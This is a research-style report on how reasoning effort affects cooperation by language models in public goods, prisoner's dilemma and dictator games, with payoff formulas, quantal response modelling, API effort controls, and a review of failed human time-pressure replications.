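# Varying reasoning effort to separate strategic calculation from cooperative disposition in language models

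## The public goods game and the reasoning setting

Large language models often give less to other players in economic games when they reason before they choose. Reasoning may help a model find the choice that pays it most without changing how much weight it gives other players' payoffs, or it may reduce that weight.

Two terms distinguish these explanations. *Strategic calculation* is working out which choice serves given aims, taking into account how others will respond. *Cooperative disposition* is how much a model's choices favour other players' payoffs, apart from any return to the model itself. A model with a strong cooperative disposition can calculate badly, and a model with none can cooperate for many rounds if it calculates that cooperating will raise its own payoff. The difference matters in practice because companies already let models negotiate and buy things on people's behalf.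 If reasoning only improves calculation, a developer can plausibly restore cooperation by giving the model a cooperative aim. That remedy seems much less reliable if reasoning itself weakens the aim.

### The payoffs

Most of the evidence comes from the public goods game, which economists use to study why people pay for things that everyone can enjoy. Each player receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a fixed factor and divides it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, write the payoff of player *i* as

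$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{\alpha \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j}{N}$$

where *e* is the endowment, *c* a player's contribution, *N* the number of players and α the multiplier. The first part is what the player kept, and the second is the player's share of the multiplied pot.

The game is a dilemma only if α lies between 1 and *N*. A player who contributes one more point then gets back α/*N*, which is less than one, while the group as a whole gets back α, which is more than one. The other players' contributions enter the formula as a separate sum that the player's choice does not affect, so contributing lowers the player's own payoff whatever the others do. Contributing nothing is therefore a *dominant strategy*, the choice that pays the chooser most in every case, and economists call a player who follows it a free rider. If α were larger than *N*, a contributor would get back more than one point for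 each point contributed, and contributing would be dominant. Game theorists call this a harmony game. It is a useful check, because a player who fails to cooperate there has probably made a mistake.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave language models a public goods game with four players, each starting with 100 points. Each player contributes all or none of their points, and the experimenters double the pot and split it equally. A contribution of 100 points therefore returns 50 to the contributor and gives 50 to each of the other three.

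| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Keeping pays 50 points more in every row. Yet all four players earn 200 if all contribute, and only 100 if none do.

This argument applies to a game played only once. In a repeated game with the same partners, contributing now may encourage others to contribute later, so even a purely selfish player may have reason to contribute. Li and Shirado's prompt tells the model that "future interaction" is uncertain. They chose this wording to avoid the drop in cooperation that often comes when players know a round is the last. So a model that contributes under this prompt might be generous, or it might be trying to encourage others to contribute in possible later rounds.

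### The prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In Li and Shirado's version, each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them all or gives them all to the partner, who receives double. Both players end with 200 if both give and with 100 if both keep. If only one gives, the giver ends with nothing and the other player with 300. Whatever the partner does, a player who keeps ends with 100 more points than by giving.

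In the dictator game, one player holds 100 points, the other holds none, and the first player decides how many to hand over. The second player makes no choice and there is no multiplier, so the giver loses one point for each point given and has almost nothing to calculate. This makes the dictator game the most direct of the three measures of disposition, although Li and Shirado's wording about future interaction applies here too.

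The three games differ in how much others gain for each point a player gives up. In the public goods game, a contributor gives up 50 points and the others gain 150 between them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the giver loses 100 and the partner gains 200. In the dictator game, the exchange is one for one. A model that contributes to the pot but keeps its points as dictator may therefore be consistent, since it can value other players' points above zero but less than its own. This idea is the starting point for a formal model of choice with an explicit weight on others.

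### Four ways to change how much a model reasons

*Reasoning effort* is the amount of reasoning a model does when it answers a question. By then, training has fixed the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. Experimenters can vary reasoning effort in four ways without changing the weights.

The oldest way to vary reasoning effort is a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Li and Shirado required GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, to list a set number of reasoning steps and then state a conclusion. They asked again whenever the model gave the wrong number of steps. This method works on almost any model, and the experimenter can read the reasoning. Its weakness is that the instruction changes the text the model responds to. *Steering thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation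 for the Claude models, suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to get more reasoning and "Answer directly without deliberating" to get less. It also warns that the effect can depend on the exact wording.

A thinking switch avoids that extra sentence. Users set it in their request to a *reasoning model*, which is trained to produce long reasoning before it answers. However, developers have been removing the option to turn thinking off. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 return an error if a user tries to disable it. OpenAI rejects the setting "none" for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google does not let users disable thinking on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

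| Developer | Reasoning can be turned off | Reasoning cannot be turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5; Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below | Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejects the off setting but accepts one that removes thinking before the answer, which has the same effect in a game played without tools. Nobody outside the companies can use the reasoning setting to see what the strongest models would choose with no reasoning at all, so experimenters have to compare a little reasoning with a lot, or use smaller and older models.

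On the newest systems, only graded effort settings remain. Anthropic's *Effort* describes five levels, from low to max. OpenAI's levels run from none to max, with a different subset for each model, and Google's run from minimal to high. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" (tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write). *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) likewise describes Google's levels as relative guidelines that don't guarantee a token count. At low effort, a Claude model can skip thinking on simple problems, and a game described in one paragraph may well count as simple.

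Effort labels are not comparable between models either. Anthropic warns that a given level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and earlier Opus models default to high, so an experimenter who compares them without setting the effort level will unintentionally test them at different levels. Effort affects everything the model writes, including the answer and any tool calls. Anthropic also inserts the chosen level into the prompt, so even this setting slightly changes the text the model receives.

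The fourth method is a token limit, which comes in two easily confused forms. The first is a budget for reasoning alone. Li and Shirado gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a budget of 6,144 tokens with reasoning turned on. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* gives a minimum of 1,024 tokens and describes the budget as a target that the model might not use in full. Anthropic has since deprecated this control, and Claude models from version 4.7 onward reject it. Google offers budgets for its Gemini 2.5 models, up to 32,768 tokens on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and notes that a model may overshoot or undershoot them.

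The other form is a hard ceiling on total output, which counts reasoning and answer together. A low ceiling is a poor way to make a model decide quickly. OpenAI warns that a model can hit the ceiling while still reasoning, so the user pays for the tokens and gets no answer. A person under a tight deadline still picks something, but a model that hits the ceiling may leave a gap in the data, and the gaps would fall mostly on the trials with the longest reasoning.

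Because these controls are approximate, an experimenter should record how much reasoning took place. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report the number of reasoning tokens for each response but do not return the raw reasoning through these interfaces. Anthropic and Google offer summaries, and Anthropic's are written by a different model. For most commercial models, the token count is therefore better evidence of how much the model reasoned than the visible text is.

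### Comparing two models

Many studies vary reasoning through a simpler between-model comparison, testing one model that reasons and another that does not. Li and Shirado paired OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with Flash-Thinking, and DeepSeek's V3 with R1. In each pair, the reasoning model cooperated less. They chose pairs released close together and assumed that the models in each pair had similar training data and architecture, but acknowledged that other differences might exist.

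One such difference is certain, because developers teach a model to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outputs and changes its weights. If this training also lowered the model's cooperative disposition, o1 would give less than GPT-4o even on a question that it answered at once, and readers of the comparison would mistake an effect of the training for an effect of the reasoning. GPT-4o and o1 also came out seven months apart, so they may differ in their data and in their *fine-tuning*, the later training that shapes a model's manner and values.

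These other differences can be large. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and the developer explained more of the variation than reasoning capability, model size or generation did. Cooperation rose in Google's models, from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, but fell in OpenAI's small models, from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano.

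Google's models allow a rough comparison between the effects of reasoning and model generation. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time and its thinking variant 26.5 percent, a gap of two points, while the gap between Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash was about twenty points. An experimenter who compared an older model without reasoning to a newer one with it could easily mistake the difference between generations for an effect of reasoning. Affonso's models played ten rounds and saw the history of play, so these figures do not carry over to one-shot games. Some of the decline in cooperation among OpenAI's models may also reflect model size, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time.

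Separately trained models can differ in competence as well. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) compares non-reasoning models with three frontier reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. The reasoning models cooperated every time in a harmony game, where cooperating is the dominant strategy, and the non-reasoning models did not. Reasoning may have removed the errors, but the two groups were also trained differently, which could explain the gap too. The experimenters also ran a variation with lower thinking depth, which comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning.

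### Comparing a model with itself

A same-weights comparison tests one model at different levels of reasoning effort. Both conditions share the same training data, fine-tuning and release date, so none of these can explain a difference in giving. Several experiments that appear to compare only different models also include same-weights comparisons. Li and Shirado tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the open model Qwen3-30B with thinking on and off, and compared GPT-4o with itself under prompts that asked for more reasoning steps. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high effort alongside their comparisons of different models.

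A model's disposition can differ from one choice to another even when its weights are the same, because its answer depends partly on what it writes while reasoning, and that text can introduce aims that the question never mentioned. Li and Shirado's prompt describes the rules and the options but doesn't tell the model to earn as much as it can. In one trial, GPT-4o still ended its list of reasoning steps with "maximizing self-interest". The model may already have been acting on that aim and used the reasoning steps to pursue it better, or the reasoning may have introduced the aim.

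## What each explanation predicts when only reasoning changes

To make the idea of valuing other players' points exact, suppose that a player values an outcome at its own payoff plus *w* times the total payoff of the other players:

$$U_i = \pi_i + w\sum_{j \neq i}\pi_j$$

The *weight on others*, *w*, measures cooperative disposition. A player with a weight of 0 is selfish, a player with a weight of 1 counts everyone's points equally, and a player with a negative weight would give up points to reduce others' points. *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 1998) traces the idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who called the weight the "coefficient of sympathy" in 1881.

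### How much a player must care before it contributes

In a public goods game with *N* players and a multiplier *m* (written α in the payoff formula above), each contributed point returns *m*/*N* to the contributor and as much to each of the other *N* − 1 players. Contributing is therefore worth more than keeping when

$$\frac{m}{N} - 1 + w(N-1)\frac{m}{N} > 0$$

Solving for *w* gives the threshold

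$$w^* = \frac{N-m}{m(N-1)}$$

In Li and Shirado's game, with four players and a doubled pot, the threshold is 2/6, or one third. With seven players and a multiplier of 1.6, it is 5.4/9.6, or about 0.56. It is one half in their prisoner's dilemma, where giving up 100 points gives the partner 200, and 1 in the dictator game. A model with a weight of 0.4 should therefore contribute to the four-player pot, defect in the prisoner's dilemma and keep everything as dictator.

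Anderson and colleagues state the same condition as a critical group size, above which a player who cares about others should contribute everything. Experiments with people fit this quite well. When each contributed point returned 0.3 points to every member, average contributions rose from 6 percent of the endowment in groups of four to 23 percent in groups of ten and 58 percent in groups of forty. The threshold weight on others' payoffs falls from 0.78 to 0.26 to 0.06 across these group sizes. Anderson and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.067 from a larger set of such experiments, which exceeds the threshold only for groups of forty, the only groups that contributed more than half of their endowment on average.

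### How reliably a player picks the better option

People and language models don't always choose the option they value more. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, brought a standard statistical rule for such imperfect choice into game theory. In its logit form, with two options, the probability of contributing is

$$P(\text{contribute}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda G}}$$

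where *G* is the value of contributing minus the value of keeping. In Li and Shirado's game *G* is 150*w* − 50. The *choice precision*, λ, measures how reliably choices follow the option with the higher value. At λ = 0 the player tosses a coin, and as λ grows the player almost always takes the better option. Large mistakes are rarer than small ones. Some economists use the inverse of λ, an error parameter that grows as choices get noisier.

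λ depends on the units of the payoffs. As *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) points out, multiplying every payoff by ten divides the fitted λ by ten, so raw values from a game with 100 points and a game with 20 tokens are not comparable. λ also depends on the *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of each token. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) reports a test in which a language model guessed which of two boxes a coloured ball came from. The fitted λ was 13.25 at a temperature of 0.5 and 8.93 at a temperature of 1. An experimenter who wants to attribute a change in λ to reasoning has to hold both the payoffs and the temperature fixed.

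### Why precision alone cannot carry a model across 50 percent

The table shows the contribution rates that the formula gives for Li and Shirado's game if more reasoning effort raises λ and changes nothing else.

| Weight on others | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 8% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 27% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 78% | 92% |

Every row moves away from 50 percent and none crosses it, because λ multiplies *G* but cannot change its sign. At every level of precision, a player below the threshold contributes less than half the time and a player above it more than half. So if a model contributes in most trials at low effort and in few at high effort, greater precision cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-4o's contributions in Li and Shirado's experiment fell in this way when the model had to reason step by step.

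This report derived the application to reasoning effort itself, but economics has a similar result. Anderson and colleagues prove that when players can contribute any amount, the average contribution lies between the selfish player's best choice and half the endowment. More error raises contributions where free riding is dominant and lowers them where contributing is dominant. Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2016), in *Error Prone Inference from Response Time*, found a matching pattern in people when they varied where the dominant choice fell in the range of possible contributions. Fast deciders gave more than slow ones when the dominant choice lay below the midpoint, and less when it lay above. If fast deciders were simply more generous, they would have given more in both cases.

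A lower weight on others is only one of several possible causes of a crossing. The model may also have misread the payoffs. A model that answers immediately might overlook the division by four and treat 100 contributed points as 200 points back, so it would contribute for selfish reasons. If reasoning corrected the mistake, its contribution rate could fall from nearly 100 percent to nearly zero while its weight on others stayed at 0. Experimenters can check for this by asking the model at each effort level to work out its own payoff for every combination of choices.

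Beliefs about the other players can have the same effect. A reciprocating player contributes only if it expects others to. If reasoning leads it to notice that free riding is the dominant strategy for everyone, it may expect the others to free ride and so stop contributing itself, even though its aims haven't changed.

A player can also treat its own choice as evidence about the others' choices. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) describes experiments by Meulemans and colleagues in which AI agents cooperated with similar agents in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues attribute this to the agent changing its prediction of what its counterpart would do when it considered an action. Such reasoning is hard to distinguish from generosity. Suppose a selfish player believes that if it contributes, the probability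 that each other player contributes is higher by *r*. In the four-player game, contributing then changes its expected payoff by 150*r* − 50. This is the earlier expression with *r* in place of *w*, so a selfish player who expects its choice to be mirrored behaves the same as a generous player who expects no mirroring, if *r* equals *w*. The dictator game separates the two because the recipient makes no choice that could mirror the giver's.

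The remaining cause is a fixed rule, and it is the most serious problem for the 50 percent argument. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, gave GPT-4o six versions of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. As first mover, GPT-4o cooperated in 94 to 100 percent of trials whatever the payoffs were. People cooperated in 18 to 43 percent, and tended to do so more often as the payoffs favored cooperation more. Lu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be applying a rule like "cooperate when possible". Such a rule adds a constant to λ*G* in the formula. At low λ the constant dominates and the model cooperates, but as λ rises the payoffs outweigh it. The cooperation rate can therefore cross 50 percent even though *w* does not change. The social heuristics hypothesis, which holds that people cooperate out of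 habits that deliberation can override, describes much the same process in humans.

Habits tied to question layout are easier to deal with. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, ran three open models with reasoning off and on, using the same weights. The game was a version of matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. With reasoning off, Gemma 4 picked whichever action came first on the list in 78.4 percent of replies, and Nemotron picked an action 48 percentage points more often when its label was Z than when it was W. If "contribute" always came first, a bias like Gemma's would lift the low-effort contribution rate well above 50 percent. Foster rotated labels and order evenly across prompts, so biases in opposite directions cancel and the average over prompts stays on the same side of 50 percent when only λ changes.

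Foster's results with reasoning on look like a large increase in precision. When the large prize was at its highest, all six models that reasoned, three open and three commercial, chose the action that could win it in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies. In equilibrium they would have chosen it half the time, because a predictable player is easy to exploit. Their choice still had the highest expected payoff unless the opponent ruled out the prize more than seven times in eight. A model in the opponent's role should therefore foresee that choice and nearly always rule out the prize. Nemotron, with reasoning on, left the prize open in 46.9 percent of replies. So reasoning can make a model follow its own payoffs reliably without making it good at predicting the other player, which is the part of strategic calculation that matters most in repeated games.

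The argument also assumes one player with one weight. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996), in *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments*, attributed people's contributions to random variation plus a few altruists. In a mixed group, the average can cross 50 percent as everyone becomes more precise, since some members move up and others down. Repeated trials of one model on one prompt avoid most of this problem, although a model whose aims vary from trial to trial would reintroduce it. Finally, the argument assumes that errors favour neither option. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without extra assumptions about errors, models of this family can fit any behaviour in any such game.

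### Cooperation that pays a selfish player

A simple condition shows when repetition gives a player with a weight of 0 enough reason to cooperate. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability δ, and that the partner cooperates until the player defects once, then defects for good. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Write *T* for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation and *P* for mutual defection. Cooperating throughout earns *R*/(1 − δ) on average. Defecting at once earns *T* in the first round and *P* in every later one, which comes to *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

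$$\delta \geq \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma pays 300, 200 and 100, so δ must be at least one half. At exactly one half, both plans earn 400 points on average. In their four-player public goods game, a lone free rider among contributors earns 250, so δ must be at least 50/150, or one third, if all three partners use the trigger. Both figures equal the threshold weights for the same games. Under Li and Shirado's prompt, a selfish model therefore has reason to cooperate with partners who use the trigger if it expects at least a one-in-two chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, or one in three in the public goods game.

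Experiments with people support the general idea. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation fell to low levels with experience when it could not be an equilibrium. Their 2016 survey of many such experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that cooperation is more likely when it can be an equilibrium. Even then it isn't guaranteed, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and a selfish player who expects its partner to defect should defect too.

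When players know which round is last, a selfish player gains nothing by cooperating in it and, reasoning backwards, has no reason to cooperate in earlier rounds either. But Anderson and colleagues explain that if the partner might be a conditional cooperator, a selfish player may do best to cooperate early and stop near the end.

### Predictions in four settings

The table compares two hypotheses about the effect of more reasoning effort. In the middle column, the model's aims and understanding of the rules stay fixed, and its choices become more precise. In the last column, reasoning lowers the weight the model gives to others.

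| Setting | Fixed aims, better calculation | Changed aims |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot dilemma | Rate moves away from 50%: down if *w* is below the threshold, up if above | Rate can fall from above 50% to below it |
| Dictator game | Little change, since there is little to calculate | Gifts shrink |
| Harmony game | Cooperation rises towards 100% | Cooperation still rises, unless *w* becomes clearly negative |
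| Repeated game with a long horizon and responsive partners | Cooperation holds or rises | Cooperation holds if the model becomes selfish, and falls if it tries to outscore its partners |

The dictator game bears most directly on *w*, but the linear model predicts that a dictator will give everything or nothing, whereas GPT-4o split the points equally in 99 percent of Li and Shirado's trials. A dislike of being ahead explains this better. Each point that a richer player hands over takes one point from the giver and narrows the gap by two, so a player who would give up more than half a point to remove one point of advantage will keep giving until the shares are equal. GPT-4o's splits were so consistent that they contained almost no noise for reasoning to remove. If the same model gave clearly less at higher effort, a change in aims would explain the drop much better than greater precision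 would. When gifts are scattered, a drop in their average is harder to interpret, since greater precision alone could cause it.

The harmony game mostly tests competence. With four players and a multiplier of 6, the threshold weight is −0.11, so selfish and generous players should both contribute everything. Only a player who wants others to do worse has a reason to hold back. A model that contributes more in this game at high effort may therefore still have become more selfish.

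In the repeated game, a fall in cooperation is informative because a selfish model that calculates well should keep cooperating with a partner who punishes defection. A fall therefore suggests that the model is competing with its partner or wrongly applying the answer to the one-shot game. This inference is much safer if the experimenter tells the model how the partner will respond, because otherwise the model may have become more pessimistic about the partner.

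### Estimating the weight and the precision together

You cannot determine both *w* and λ from one contribution rate, because the rate depends only on their combined effect, λ*G*. A rate of 27 percent in Li and Shirado's public goods game fits both a player with a weight of 0.2 and λ at 0.05 and a selfish player with λ at 0.02. A second game can separate them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the player with a weight of 0.2 would cooperate about 5 percent of the time and the selfish player about 12 percent.

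Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, used this idea with people. In groups of two or four, 32 students each made ten one-shot decisions about how many of 25 tokens to contribute, with no feedback between decisions. A kept token was worth 5 cents. A contributed token returned 2 or 4 cents to the contributor and between 2 and 12 cents to each other member. Students gave more when giving cost them less and when it helped others more. Noise alone can account for the effect of cost, but not for the effect of the benefit to others. The fitted weight on others' earnings was 0.10, so a typical student would give up 10 cents to bring someone else a dollar. Estimates for individual students ranged from about −0.5 to 0.45.

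Several recent papers fit models of this kind to language models. Lu and colleagues jointly estimated GPT-4o's preferences and error parameter from 50 simulated sessions of 18 scenarios each. GPT-4o's estimated dislike of being ahead was 0.61 per point, compared with 0.24 for people, and was large enough to produce equal splits in a dictator game. Its error parameter was 1.77, compared with 7.19 for people, so its choices were about four times as precise. But a model that cooperates by rule and ignores payoffs would also look like a precise player with strong social preferences. Lu and colleagues therefore treat the estimates as a summary of behaviour and don't claim to have recovered GPT-4o's true preferences.

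*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) studied agents built on the open model Llama-3.3-70B, which made decisions in pairs under personas that set their attitude to risk. The agents' average weight on their partner was 0.21, compared with 0.34 for people. It was 0.31 when both agents had risk-seeking personas and zero when a risk-seeking agent was paired with a neutral one. This suggests that instructions that never mention generosity can shift a model's estimated weight on others.

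*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) is the most thorough attempt. It tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in a public goods game, a game about preventing a shared loss and a game about managing a shared resource. Each model played one to five rounds against a scripted partner whose rule the prompt disclosed, so wrong guesses about the partner could not be mistaken for selfishness. Each game had 500 scenarios, and the models played 100 of them ten times to measure how much their choices varied. Besides preferences and precision, the model fitted to their choices allows for short-sighted planning, discounting of later rounds, a tendency to repeat the last choice, and random lapses.

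Abels and colleagues checked the method by giving the models personas with known priorities. The partner's estimated share of the weight on money averaged 0.05 for personas meant to care only about their own payoff and 0.93 for those meant to care only about the partner's. The joint model also predicted unseen choices better than a version that fixed preferences at the persona's stated priorities and fitted only the decision errors. Intermediate priorities were harder to recover, with intended weights of one third and one half on money estimated at 0.47 and 0.48. They also warn that joint estimation does not prove a unique split between preferences and errors, since low giving can come from a low weight on others, short-sighted planning or discounting.

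In their experiments without personas, the models valued their own and the partner's payoffs about equally when making isolated choices about how to divide money (a *w* near 1), but the estimated weight was close to 0 in all three games. The gap persisted in the final round, where a failure to plan ahead could not explain it. A model's weight on others may therefore depend on whether it is dividing a sum or playing a game, so a stable gift in the dictator game does not guarantee a stable weight in the public goods game.

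A model's choices also don't show how it made them. Ferraz and colleagues fitted a precision parameter to four open models across 144 one-shot games and recorded the models' internal activity as they played. Two versions of Qwen2.5, one before and one after instruction training, chose almost identically, but the internal signal for how strongly the payoffs favoured an action helped predict the choice only in the trained version. Two models, or one model at two effort levels, could therefore receive the same *w* and λ but arrive at their choices differently.

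## Time pressure in people: the 2012 experiments and their failed replications

Psychologists and economists studied whether thinking makes people less generous years before anyone tested this in language models. They could not set a person's reasoning effort directly, so they controlled how long people had to decide. *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) reports the best-known experiments of this kind, in a set of ten studies using economic games. Li and Shirado later adapted its title for their work on language models.

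Several of the ten studies recorded how long people took to decide, and faster deciders cooperated more across a range of games. This is weak evidence because quick and slow deciders may differ in many other ways, so Rand, Greene and Nowak also controlled the time. In Study 6, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played a one-shot public goods game with four players and a doubled pot, a set-up that Li and Shirado later used. A random half of the players had to decide within ten seconds, and the rest had to wait at least ten seconds. Study 7 repeated the design with college students in a laboratory. The hurried players gave more in both studies, by 15.31 percentage points of the endowment in the laboratory, counting only students who kept to their time limit.

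Other studies used a writing task instead of a clock. In Study 9, some participants wrote a paragraph about a time when intuition had led them in the right direction or careful reasoning in the wrong one. Others wrote about the reverse, and then everyone played the same one-shot game. Among people who had never taken part in such a study, those who had written in favor of intuition gave more than those who had written in favor of reasoning, while among experienced participants the two groups gave about the same.

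Rand, Greene and Nowak concluded that people's first impulse in these games is to cooperate and that reflection can undermine it.

### The social heuristics hypothesis

Their explanation is the *social heuristics hypothesis*. In daily life people meet the same partners again, acquire reputations and face punishment for cheating, so cooperating is usually in their interest. They learn to cooperate by habit and carry the habit into the laboratory, where an anonymous one-shot game has none of these incentives. According to the hypothesis, deliberation adjusts their response to the game at hand, and the adjustment always favours self-interest.

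A difference between hurried and unhurried players should therefore appear only where the habit and the game's incentives point in different directions.

| What daily life has rewarded | What pays the player most in the game | Predicted effect of hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Free riding | Hurried players give more |
| Cooperation | Contributing (a harmony game) | Little or none |
| Selfishness | Free riding | Little or none |
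| Selfishness | Contributing | Hurried players give less |

The same reasoning applies to differences between people and between games. People who have played many laboratory games may have learned that the habit fails there, which would explain the result for experienced participants in Study 9. In Study 10, Rand, Greene and Nowak found that the size of the effect was also related to people's experience of cooperation outside the laboratory. *Social dilemma cooperation* extends the argument to the dictator game. The choice that is usually advantageous may differ between a one-way transfer and a prisoner's dilemma, so a result about intuition in one game need not hold in the other.

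On this account, reflection doesn't change people's aims. The habit was already a rough way of serving self-interest, and reflection replaces it with a more exact one. The hypothesis therefore belongs with the explanations in which thinking improves calculation, even though the phrase "calculated greed" suggests a change of motive.

### The replications

Tinghög, Andersson and Bonn (2013), in *Intuition and cooperation reconsidered*, described five experiments with about 2,500 people in three countries, none of which confirmed the time-pressure result. They attributed the original finding to an analysis that left out the roughly 50 percent of hurried participants who failed to answer in time.

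Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014), in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, reasoned that if people learn to cooperate by dealing with other people, the habit should not operate when the other players are computers that contribute at random. Their first experiment therefore varied whether the partners were people or computers, whether the player knew the partners' contributions, and whether the player had to hurry or wait. Time pressure made no significant difference with either kind of partner. In the condition closest to the 2012 study, hurried players gave 20.8 of 40 cents and delayed players gave 17.1. The difference is in the predicted direction, but with only 33 and 35 people in the two groups it could easily be chance. The experimenters excluded only three people for missing the deadline, so the experiment largely avoided the problem that Tinghög and colleagues had raised.

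Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester had explained the payoffs more fully than the original experimenters and included a worked example, which might have prompted everyone to reflect. They then restored the original procedure one step at a time, starting with the instructions, then the slider with which players chose an amount, and finally having delayed players keep track of the time themselves. The differences between hurried and delayed players were 0, −1.9 and 2.4 cents out of 40. A last experiment, with 74 people who reported no experience of such games, gave a difference of −2.3 cents. Across all eight comparisons in the paper, the combined effect was slightly negative and not significant.

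Camerer and colleagues (2018) included the 2012 paper in a project that re-ran social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science* between 2010 and 2015. FORRT's *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that attempt as a failure because the pooled test of all the new data showed no significant effect in the original direction.

The largest direct test of Study 7 is Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*. Twenty-one laboratories in 12 countries registered their plans, then ran the same script with 3,596 students. David Rand supplied the original materials, vetted the protocol and suggested adding on-screen timers. Each student received $4 or a local equivalent and chose how much to put into a pot that was doubled and shared among four people.

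With everyone included, hurried students gave 0.37 percentage points less than delayed students (95 percent confidence interval for the difference, −2.60 to 1.86). The same calculation on the original data shows hurried participants giving 8.6 points more, with an interval from −1.84 to 19.00, so the original study was too small to establish an effect on this measure. The difference in individual laboratories ranged from −9.36 to 7.87 points, about the spread that chance would produce if the true effect were the same everywhere.

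The result changed completely when Bouwmeester and colleagues followed the original analysis and dropped everyone who broke the time limit.

| Participants included | Number | Hurried minus delayed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,596 | −0.37 |
| Only those with no experience of similar studies | 2,000 | −2.19 |
| Only those who understood the payoffs | 2,304 | −0.64 |
| Only those who kept to the time limit | 2,276 | 10.37 |
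| Only those who met all three conditions | 792 | 12.34 |

The laboratories reproduced about two thirds of the original 15.31-point gap, but only when they applied the original rule for excluding participants.

### How dropping the disobedient creates a gap

Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, so a later difference between them must come from the treatment or from chance. This holds only if the groups stay intact. In the replication, 65.9 percent of the students told to hurry answered too late, while only 7.5 percent of those told to wait answered too early. Excluding these students left the hurried group with only those who could read a screen and move a slider in ten seconds, while the delayed group still contained nearly everyone.

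Dropping the rule-breakers matters because quick people tend to give more, as the 2012 paper reported. Even if the time limit had no effect on anyone, dropping them could produce the whole 10.37-point gap. This would happen if about a third of people were naturally quick and gave about 15 points more than the rest.

This happened in the Danish laboratory. Its hurried students gave 53.5 percent of their money on average and its delayed students 61.0 percent, the opposite of the prediction. Among students who obeyed the instructions, the figures were 73.3 and 60.0 percent, so the exclusions moved the hurried group's average from 7.5 points below the delayed group's to 13.3 points above it. It follows from these averages that the 65 students excluded for missing the deadline gave about 41 percent, and the nine excluded for answering too early gave about 72 percent, almost the same as the students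 who hurried as instructed.

An *intent-to-treat* analysis keeps everyone in the group to which chance assigned them. It avoids this bias, but if most people ignore an instruction, it will show little effect even if obeying the instruction would have had a large one. In the Indian laboratory, an extreme case, only eight of the 88 hurried students met the deadline, and the two groups took almost equally long to decide, 41.1 and 42.5 seconds on average. Elsewhere, hurried students took roughly half as long as delayed ones, though seldom less than ten seconds.

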